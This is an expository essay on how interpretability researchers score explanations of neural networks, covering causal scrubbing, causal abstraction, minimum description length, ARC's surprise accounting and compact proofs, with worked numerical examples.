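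They used web text, keeping only prompts that ended in a token after which induction tends to be especially helpful. They didn't check whether induction would give the right answer on any particular prompt. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. When they ran the two induction heads on a different text and the rest of the model as normal, the loss rose to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 difference that it recovers. It scores 0% if the induction heads do no better than they would on a different text, and 100% if they work as well as normal.

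An attention head uses three kinds of vector. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to decide where to look, and then copies a value from there. The standard account of induction makes a claim about each one:

- The value comes directly from the token's embedding, the vector that represents a token before any layer has changed it.
- The query comes directly from the embedding of the current token.
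- The key comes from head 0.0, which has stored the identity of the token before.

Tested separately, these claims restored 90%, 51% and 79% of the difference. Tested together, they restored 35%. Redwood Research took this as a sign that the account was too simple, and then revised it four times.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
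| Add the average effect of all layer 0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four layer 0 heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describe three of those heads by a simple rule, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Many heads in layer 0 attend partly to the current token, so the token's vector reaches the induction heads in a predictably altered form, which they could have adapted to during training. To account for this, the first revision of the hypothesis included the average attention of every layer 0 head, but still treated variation from one text to another as unimportant. This change helped the queries most.

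The second revision gave the queries and keys access to the current token and the two before it. The researchers suspected that the induction heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as in X A B followed later by X A. They tried other sets of positions, and these three tokens were the smallest set that captured nearly all the benefit.

The third dealt with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which to varying degrees attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Those copies fall in different places in each text, so an average attention pattern misses them. The researchers stopped averaging these heads, along with head 0.0, and ran them normally when computing queries and keys, and the score reached 91%.

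The researchers were happy with that figure but thought the hypothesis wasn't specific enough, because it now left four heads intact without an account of what those heads did. In the fourth revision, they made a claim about three of them. Copies of a token have the same embedding, so a layer 0 head that attends to the copies should produce about the same output as one that attends only to the current token. The researchers put this simpler rule into the queries, took the remaining difference from the other text, and returned the keys to their form in the second revision. The score was 86%, and they reported this version as their result.

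By fidelity alone, the 91% hypothesis was better than the 86% one the researchers chose, and leaving the induction heads and their inputs unchanged would have scored 100%. They gave up five percentage points, or about 0.003 of loss, for a hypothesis that explained more. They used their judgment to decide how much fidelity to trade for a smaller hypothesis, so the study has no measure of whether 86% was a better compromise than 76% or 91%.

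The score was still useful because it showed that the standard account was inadequate, and the separate results for queries, keys and values showed where to look next. Each revision also followed from something specific about the heads, such as how they attend to repeated tokens. But while the increase from 62% to 76% came from a better idea of how the heads match tokens, the increase from 76% to 91% came largely from leaving heads unexplained, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

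### The whole-network objection

The problem becomes more serious when the person proposing an explanation has an incentive to score well. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Evan Hubinger (2023) argued that AI developers should have to show that they understand their models, as well as test how the models behave. Such a rule needs a way to measure understanding. Hubinger considered causal scrubbing, but objected that it shows that an explanation is sufficient but not that every part of it is necessary. A developer could therefore pass by claiming that the entire model is relevant to every behavior.

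A commenter from Redwood replied that the team was experimenting with explanations trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization also used to train neural networks. The team penalized larger explanations more, measuring size as the number of residual stream dimensions that the model uses for the behavior, according to the explanation. An adversary could also put back parts that were labeled unimportant in an explanation, and the explanation failed if this had a sizable effect on the predictions.

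The penalty turns causal scrubbing into a length-penalized score and directly answers the objection, because the whole-network explanation now loses points for every dimension. However, the reply did not specify how to weigh length against fidelity, and it acknowledged that the approach would not address every concern about using causal scrubbing to understand models.

Redwood Research did not design the original method to choose between hypotheses. In the appendix, Redwood agrees that researchers prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but treats defining specificity as out of scope. The method tests the predictions of whatever hypothesis a researcher supplies, so the whole-network hypothesis should score well, because it correctly predicts that the network will behave like itself.

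That defense works for a researcher testing an existing hypothesis, but not for a search for new ones. Redwood's main post lists automated searches for the most predictive hypotheses among the method's uses, and a search that maximizes the score will find the whole-network hypothesis unless something excludes it.

The appendix leaves open how to reward specific explanations: "We don't know (but haven't thought about it that much)." Its one suggestion is a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy, a measure of randomness in bits. Suppose the network has four paths, each with its own copy of the input, and there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, so choosing one input at random takes 10 bits.

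- If the copies are independent, their entropy is 40 bits.
- If all four must agree on one yes-or-no feature that half of the inputs have, it is 37 bits.
- If every difference between inputs matters, all four copies must be the same input, and it is 10 bits.

The second hypothesis uses 3 bits and the third uses 30, so a budget of 5 bits would admit the second and exclude the third. Someone would still have to choose the budget, and a tight one could exclude correct explanations. In the appendix, the researchers expect honest explanations to be very large in networks whose neurons each serve several unrelated purposes. They suggest that these explanations will generally be as big as a rewritten network in which every component has a single purpose, and they couldn't see how to avoid this.

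### An adversary who adds detail

The appendix discusses a different repair at greater length, one aimed at false hypotheses. An adversary may add any detail to a hypothesis. If some addition changes the scrubbed result considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. The test combines two hypotheses with an operation called join, which permits a swap only if both hypotheses do.

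One of Redwood Research's examples shows why this helps. A model plays a game in which it sees a number and is asked for the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that the model can't compute. Half of the rounds are easy and half are hard. In an easy round, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In a hard round, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always earns 0. The model's best policy is to guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and to say "I don't know" in hard ones. Its overall average is then 0.25.

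The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds and gives the correct answer in hard ones. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with another on which, according to the hypothesis, the model gives the same answer.

- In a hard round, the replacement is another hard input half of the time, and the model says "I don't know". The rest of the time it is an easy input on which the model's guess happens to be the right answer for the hard round, which earns 10 points. The average is 5.
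- In an easy round, the model gives its original guess half of the time and "I don't know" otherwise. The average is 0.25.

The scrubbed model therefore averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the real model's average. Its good results in the hard rounds come entirely from the hypothesis, which uses the correct answers to choose the replacements.

The adversary can expose this by adding one claim to the hypothesis, that easy and hard inputs are not interchangeable. The combined hypothesis permits swaps only between rounds of the same kind. The model now outputs "I don't know" in every hard round and keeps its own guess in every easy one, so the average returns to 0.25. The large drop shows that the original hypothesis ignored something important. According to Redwood, explicitly checking for such additions solves all of the counterexamples in its appendix.

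The whole-network hypothesis survives, however. It permits no swaps, so joining it with anything else produces the same hypothesis and the same result. If anything, the repair encourages larger hypotheses, because the safest defense against an adversary who adds missing details is to include them all from the start. In the reply to Hubinger, the adversary therefore catches explanations that leave out too much, while the penalty discourages those that include too much.

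Under this scheme, either party may redraw the network as a different graph that computes the same function, and two such graphs may have shapes that no join can combine. The appendix calls this a pretty bad problem and says that ARC, a research organization working on formal explanations of neural networks, had tried for some time without solving it. The researchers also suspected that no efficient test could reject every false explanation.

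### Size hidden in the translation

Redrawing a network can also make a large hypothesis look small. According to the appendix, the redrawn graph could even be a lookup table that lists the output for every input. The table would count as one node, however many entries it has.

A similar loophole exists in causal abstraction, a related approach that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a few intermediate variables and looks for the network's version of each one. Since a variable may be spread across many neurons, the researcher first applies an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that each variable has its own block of numbers. The test then has four steps:

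1. Run the network on two inputs and apply the map to the activations of one layer.
2. Copy the block for one variable from the second run into the first.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the answer matches what the algorithm gives after the same change to its variable.

The share of matches, called interchange intervention accuracy, is a fidelity-only score. Researchers usually train the alignment map to maximize it, but allow only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations.

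Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
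- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables. When the test changes a variable, the reversed map can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map performs the algorithm's computation and the network only has to carry the information.

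The theorem shows that such a map exists, but the map might be impossible to learn from limited data or might fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, so they also trained maps and measured their accuracy on held-out tests.

In one experiment, a three-layer network took two pairs of short vectors and had to output true if both pairs matched or neither did, and false otherwise. With linear maps between the network and an algorithm that computes both comparisons, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate results. With a nonlinear map, a ten-layer network, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer and so no longer suggested where those results were kept. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random parameters.

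The other main experiment used the name-completion task and Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records the order of the two names. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even after full training.

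The experiments did not always match the theorem. For an algorithm that stores the first vector in the matching task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map, which is about chance. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small here. Still, the results on random networks show that a high score can come from the map alone. Counting the algorithm's variables would not reveal this, because the name-completion algorithm has one variable whether the map is a rotation or a deep network.

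The map size needed for high accuracy did carry information about the model, since simpler maps were enough once the model was trained. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn name completion at around step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, even before training began, so its score gave no information about what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once training was complete.

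This suggests penalizing complex maps, but Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Limiting maps to linear functions penalizes complexity implicitly, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which growing evidence contradicts for some concepts. Researchers had the same dispute years earlier over probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can memorize the answers. Researchers proposed several remedies, including measuring a probe by its description length, but never settled on one.

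## How can fidelity and length be added up in bits?

A penalized score needs a trade-off weight because fidelity and size usually come in different units, and the network itself doesn't determine how many edges a percentage point of fidelity is worth. If both quantities are in bits, a researcher can add them without a weight. Statisticians have chosen between models of data this way since the 1970s, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has adapted the method to explanations of neural networks.

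### Minimum description length

The number of digits it takes to write down a series of measurements depends on the model that one assumes produced them. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that makes the description shortest. This settles both how many parameters the model has and what values they take. The idea became known as the minimum description length (MDL) principle. In its simplest form, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest value of

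total bits = L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis, so it measures what the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives three example sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so it has some regularity but not much.

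An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. If a fifth of the digits in a 10,000-digit binary sequence are 1s, each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32 bits, so the digits take about 7,219 bits in all. Stating how many 1s there are takes about 13 more bits, because there are 10,001 possible counts. The two parts total about 7,233 bits, compared with 10,000 for copying out the digits.

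The sum also penalizes needless complexity. Given any 20 points on a graph with different horizontal positions, some polynomial of degree 19 or less passes through all of them, so no straight line can fit them better. But describing the polynomial can take up to 20 coefficients, while describing a line takes only two. If the points lie close to a line, correcting the line's errors will take fewer bits than writing down the extra coefficients.

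Measuring both fidelity and length in bits seems to remove the need to choose a weight between them. Adding one bit to the hypothesis is worthwhile if it shortens the description of the data by more than one bit.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post by Jacob Hilton, applies a similar sum to what ARC calls heuristic explanations. A proof about a network has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that have little to do with the behavior in question. ARC thinks this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. A heuristic explanation instead gives a best guess, based on the assumption that the parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate that a tenth of them are 0. The guess can be revised if someone later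 finds more structure.

Surprise here has its meaning from information theory: an event of probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. ARC scores an explanation by

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences or free choices in the explanation. The second depends on how likely the behavior would be by chance for someone who accepts the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

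Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves each receive all eight inputs and contain seven gates, and a final gate combines their outputs. Each gate is an AND or an OR, and some of the wires into the gates have a NOT on them. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, even though its arrangement looks random.

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output. Each output therefore has a surprise of 1 bit, and the total is 256 bits.

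The final gate is an OR, and stating this adds 1 bit to the explanation's length because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE output now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs, this comes to 106.25 bits.

Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs, counting the two wires into the final gate. In the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. The pattern of NOTs takes 15 more bits, for a total of 16.

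The paired wires at the start therefore always carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. The outputs of the gates they lead to are also opposite if the gates are of different types, and unrelated on average if they are of the same type. Each layer thus halves the correlation, which is −0.125 at the final gate. That gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which has a probability of 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.781, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits.

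**Pattern of all gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating this pattern takes 7 bits, bringing the total to 23. By De Morgan's laws, under which NOT (A AND B) equals (NOT A) OR (NOT B), the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
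|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of all gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Lookup table | 256 | 0 | 256 |

The last row is a lookup table that lists the circuit's output for each input, at one bit per entry. A fidelity-only score counts only the bits left unexplained, so it rates the table the same as the 23-bit explanation. When length is included, the table's total is 233 bits higher than that explanation's, and no better than the total with no explanation.

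The whole-network hypothesis can be scored the same way. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires that may or may not have a NOT, so a complete description takes 45 bits. Anyone who has it can run the circuit on all 256 inputs and see that the answer is always TRUE. The total is 45 + 0, which is worse than 23, so the charge for length counts against the whole-network hypothesis, which fidelity alone could not do. The complete description still scores better than the lookup table, but only because the score ignores the computing time for the 256 runs.

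Describing the pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net gain of only 0.08 bits. But the next step, which takes 7 bits and saves 91, depends on it. An automated search that added one claim at a time and required a clear gain from each would stop at the final gate, with a total more than four times the best one.

Hilton also suggests stopping the search once the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. A random circuit would have a 1 in 2²³ chance of having the complete pattern, so finding one by trial and error would take about 8 million attempts. Hilton instead built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation, so there is no further pattern to find except by chance. The comparison is much harder for a trained network because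 nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization the training supplied.

### The amount of data sets the weight

The sum has no visible trade-off weight, but it does depend on how many inputs the explanation has to cover. Suppose that a researcher wants to explain the output on only n of the 256 inputs. The explanation based on the final gate then costs 1 + 0.415n bits in total, while the pattern of all gates still costs 23. The longer explanation is better only if

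23 < 1 + 0.415n,

which means that n must exceed 53. With 50 inputs, the best explanation is that the final gate is an OR. With 60, it is the complete pattern. The circuit is the same in both cases.

Dividing the total by n turns it into an ordinary penalized score:

total / n = bits left unexplained per input + (1/n) × bits for the explanation.

The trade-off weight is 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, so it is 0.004 for all 256 inputs and 0.019 for 53. The researcher now sets the weight indirectly, by deciding how much data to explain.

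ARC notes that its total closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between statistical models, and the BIC has the same property. For models that fit a line or its equivalent in more dimensions, *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares* gives it as

BIC = (n/2) log σ² + ((k + 1)/2) log n,

where n is the number of data points, σ² is the average squared error and k + 1 is the number of parameters. If a researcher collects 2,000 data points instead of 1,000 and the average error stays the same, the error term doubles. The price of a parameter only rises from 5.0 to 5.5 bits. More data therefore makes extra parameters easier to justify.

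This is sensible for predicting new data, since a pattern that holds over more observations is less likely to be a coincidence. It is less clearly sensible for explaining a network, because a researcher can run the network on as many inputs as the budget allows. Suppose a language model has 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, or 1.6 billion bits, and a very short explanation of it leaves an extra 0.1 bits unexplained per token. The whole-network hypothesis has the lower total once the data exceed 16 billion tokens, and developers routinely train language models on trillions. With enough data, the sum in bits ranks explanations almost as a fidelity-only score would.

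The Boolean circuit has only 256 possible inputs, but a language model has far too many to try them all. When a reader raised this, ARC agreed that sampling was the most natural way to estimate total surprise in practice, but pointed out that a sample can still lead to an explanation that covers the inputs outside it. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs would probably still arrive at the 23-bit explanation, and could then see that it outputs TRUE on all of them.

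### What a gate costs

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only 1 bit. Identifying which of the 15 gates it is takes about 4 more bits.

ARC answered that the number of bits depends on a reference class, meaning the population of circuits one compares this circuit with. Hilton's figures are for a population in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire has an even chance of having a NOT. If three quarters of the gates in the population were ORs, noticing an OR would add 0.415 bits and noticing an AND would add 2. ARC acknowledged that its choice of population was somewhat arbitrary and that this was an obstacle to defining surprise accounting formally. It was preparing a paper on the subject, but said the core issue remained unresolved.

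Changing the number of bits per choice has the same effect as changing the trade-off weight. If every choice in the explanation took 2 bits instead of 1, the complete pattern would take 46 bits and the final gate 2. The complete pattern would then need more than 106 inputs to score better than the final gate, twice as many as before.

Grünwald describes the same problem in MDL. Once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, there is only one reasonable way to calculate L(D | H). But the hypothesis itself can be short in one code and very long in another, so without a principle for choosing the code, the result could be arbitrary. A neural network's parameters are real numbers that have to be rounded before they can be written down, so even the number of bits per parameter is a choice. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this precision itself affects the trade-off.

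The length of the shortest program that prints a given dataset differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant, however long the dataset is. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) similarly proves that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that their shortest total for any dataset is within a constant of what any other two-part code can achieve. With enough data, the choice between universal codes hardly affects the total per data point.

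The constant can still be large, and Grünwald warns that for small samples the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. In the Boolean example, the two lowest totals are 23 bits for the pattern of all gates and 45 for the complete description, a difference of 22. Switching to a language that added 30 bits to the first total and none to the second would reverse their order.

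### A simpler circuit is not an explanation

When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from MDL, ARC replied that both use the same basic idea but solve different problems. MDL selects a model for a dataset, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of an existing model.

If the dataset consists of the 256 inputs, each paired with the answer TRUE, MDL would select a circuit that always outputs TRUE instead of Hilton's circuit. If the circuit has to consist of gates, x₁ OR (NOT x₁) would do. By Hilton's way of counting, this takes about 9 bits: 1 for the type of gate, 2 for the presence or absence of NOTs, and 6 for picking one of eight inputs twice. That is well below 23 bits, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit always outputs TRUE.

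A short description of the behavior can therefore score better than a real explanation unless some other rule excludes it. Surprise accounting requires the explanation to point out structure in the given circuit and derive the behavior from it, but counting bits does not enforce this requirement.

ARC met the same difficulty in later work. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of using an explanation to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in the same running time. ARC no longer adds the explanation's length to the error, but caps it at roughly the size of the network's list of parameters. An explanation could meet the first version of this goal by simply stating the average output, so ARC now requires one explanation to accurately answer randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC's executive director added an allowance for unusually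 specific questions in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a critique by a former ARC researcher. A question that takes n bits to specify may come with n extra bits of explanation.

ARC has also looked for a measure that separates structure from randomness. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. By this measure random strings are the most complex, although they have no structure to explain. In a 2026 overview, ARC points to a related measure, sophistication, which counts only the bits needed to specify a set of similar strings. The remaining bits, which pick out one member of the set, must look random.

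The Boolean circuit's complete 45-bit description divides cleanly into 23 bits that specify the pattern and 22 that pick out one of the roughly 4 million circuits sharing it. All of these circuits always output TRUE, and Hilton set nearly all of the 22 bits at random. Real networks divide much less cleanly. The ARC overview calls compression the organization's best current guess at how to communicate structure, but says ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type.

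### When a lookup table is good enough

Networks memorize many facts, and it isn't obvious whether a table of those facts counts as an explanation. ARC considers the table good enough unless an explanation of how the network generalizes has a lower total surprise.

Suppose a network can add any two numbers from 0 to 99. A table of all 10,000 sums takes 80,000 bits at 8 bits each, but a description of how the network adds digits and carries would probably be much shorter. If another network has memorized 10,000 random 8-bit numbers, its table is just as long, but there is no general method to describe.

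A researcher often can't tell which case applies. As Grünwald explains, no program can find the shortest description of every dataset, so someone who settles for a table may know only that nobody has found anything shorter. ARC is betting that short explanations are common. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it.

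The shortest explanation may also include knowledge that the network doesn't have. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes a hypothetical model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity would look better by most intuitive measures. Searching for the best score could therefore mean rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use. The paper also raises the problem of where explanation should stop. A model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if researchers may also treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as needing no explanation, they learn nothing about why it does.

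In the 2026 reply, ARC's executive director gives up the idea that some facts about the network's own computation need no explanation. ARC now aims to explain everything the network computes. It takes as given only facts about the network's input data, and prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so assuming it would add a lot to the description length. This is a reasonable use of description length, but ARC has not yet tested it. According to the reply, a test has to wait until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

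### Compositional description length

Gauderis and colleagues prefer to require a minimum fidelity rather than add fidelity and length together. They use description length to define the size that a researcher should then minimize. They start with the two-part code, treating the network's behavior as the data and its explanation as the hypothesis. The total is the complexity of the explanation plus the number of bits needed to correct it until it matches the network.

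The difficulty is that complexity depends on who reads the explanation. What takes a specialist one word may take a newcomer a page. Gauderis and colleagues therefore measure the route by which a researcher arrives at the explanation. They draw the network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box computes some function, and define the compositional description length as the sum of two costs:

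- **Structural cost:** the bits needed to describe the diagram and the function in each box. This depends only on the network and how the researcher has divided it up.
- **Alignment cost:** the bits needed to describe the method that translates those functions into terms a person understands. This depends on the reader.

This sum is provably an upper bound on the length of the explanation, and the proof has two steps. Applying the translation method to the network's function produces the explanation, so the explanation needs no more bits than the function and the method together. The function, in turn, needs no more bits than the diagram and the contents of its boxes. Researchers can therefore work on the structural cost, which a computer can calculate, without first measuring what people find easy to understand.

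However, lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the explanation itself has become shorter. A new diagram could lower the bound from 2,000 bits to 1,700 while the shortest explanation still takes 500.

Their worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colors. They charge 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Structural cost |
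|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes, with color using part of the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| Separate pathways for animal and color | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The total number of bits falls at each step, and the diagram that needs the fewest is also the one that separates the two tasks. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each element and parameter matters less than the direction of the change. That is true of the last step, which reduces both elements and parameters, but the comparison with the single box does depend on the bits assigned. At 1 bit per parameter instead of 8, the single box would need 48 + 256 = 304 bits and the separate pathways 144 + 200 = 344, so the diagram with no visible structure would need fewer bits. This is the reference-class problem again, since the number of bits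 per wire relative to the number per parameter acts as a trade-off weight.

Gauderis and colleagues call a new diagram more parsimonious only if it saves at least as many structural bits as it adds in alignment cost, the bits needed to interpret its parts. Separating the animal and color pathways saves 80 bits, so it is an improvement unless the new boxes take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. They argue that the alignment cost doesn't rise here, which is plausible because the new diagram only removes a connection. It could rise in other cases. For example, replacing simple linear parts with fewer nonlinear ones might shorten the diagram but make each part much harder to describe.

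One way to guarantee that the costs move together is to choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to diagrams that are easier to interpret, such as sparse ones. Any change that lowers the structural cost would then also lower the total. But designing such a code requires already knowing which diagrams people find easier, and that information was missing to begin with.

The interpreter also chooses the explanation's vocabulary, the inputs on which it has to hold and how much error to tolerate. The framework is stricter about fidelity than surprise accounting is, because a reader must be able to reconstruct the function of every component the explanation covers, to within the chosen error. This excludes the 9-bit circuit that ignores its inputs, as well as empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". It would probably also exclude Hilton's 23-bit explanation as an account of individual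 gates, because that explanation specifies how the gates in each pair are related but not which one is the AND.

Other researchers apply description length either to a network's activations, using sparse dictionaries, or to its parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues, who work with parameters, caution that a short description of the parameters used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

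A count of bits also doesn't include the work needed to use a description. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of a human reader. The 2026 ARC overview gives the extreme example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without human training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is enough to specify the entire network, but anyone using that program to learn about the network would have to run the training again. ARC tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

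## Can size be charged as computing time instead?

Length and running time can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For the Boolean circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs, "run it on every input" is a very short explanation to someone who already has the circuit, but following it takes 3,840 steps (15 gates evaluated 256 times). The 256-bit lookup table is much longer but gives any one output in a single step. The 23-bit explanation does well on both measures, because confirming the pattern takes about 23 comparisons and no runs of the circuit.

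The table is quick to use for someone who trusts its entries, but checking them against the circuit takes the same 3,840 steps as before. Anyone who scores explanations by running time therefore has to decide whether to count the checking.

### Explanations as proofs

In the compact proofs approach, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. They score the explanation on how close b is to the true accuracy and on the proof's length, measured as the computing time needed to check it.

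Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain computation never returns a number above the true accuracy for any network of this type. The second is a step-by-step record of that computation on the particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, and its length is proportional to the computation's running time. Gross and colleagues therefore measure proof length in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

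They tested the approach on a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. All the models use the same method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

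The brute-force proof doesn't use the explanation and runs the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The cubic proof uses part of the explanation. Suppose the input is 5, 12, 40, 20. Simpler inputs can be made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, such as 5, 5, 40, 20. The researchers proved that if the model answers 40 on every one of these simpler inputs, it must also answer 40 on the original. The proof then has to cover only combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. Subcubic proofs avoid going through even these combinations, for example by treating all numbers well below the maximum alike and assuming the worst case among them.

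| Proof | FLOPs | Average lower bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof's guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points below brute force's, and the proof needs about 4 million times less computation. The saving grows with the length of the input. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% for these models in under two minutes.

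The last column measures how much each proof leaves unexplained. It counts the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behavior fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. The brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so its count includes a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ in all. Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer free parameters. The researchers couldn't find a bound for the copying step that was quick to compute, apparently because they didn't know how the model copies 64 different numbers through a vector with only 32 entries.

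Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the explanation matched the model more closely. Many subcubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single largest component, which depends only on the size of the number attended to. This component was on average about 620 times as strong as the next largest, but the ratio varied from model to model. Bounds tended to be tighter for models with higher ratios, which the simplification distorts less. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

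Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, but it has no weight for trading one against the other. Gross and colleagues plot the bound against the number of FLOPs and do not say which point on the frontier to choose.

### Why the bounds loosen

A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of a network take the values that would hurt performance most, even though these worst cases often can't all happen together. Causal scrubbing instead gives those parts values from random inputs.

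Suppose the model's margin for the correct answer is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 when the largest number is low, and 10 and 0 when it is high. The margin is always 10, but a proof that saves time by taking the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, so it cannot show that the answer is right. The refinement in the table fixes cases like this by calculating how the second part varies on average with the largest number, and moving that variation into the first part before taking any minimum. This doubled the average bound in about the same computing time, but only because the researchers knew which quantities varied together.

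The errors compounded where the researchers knew of no such structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying the final product causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers.

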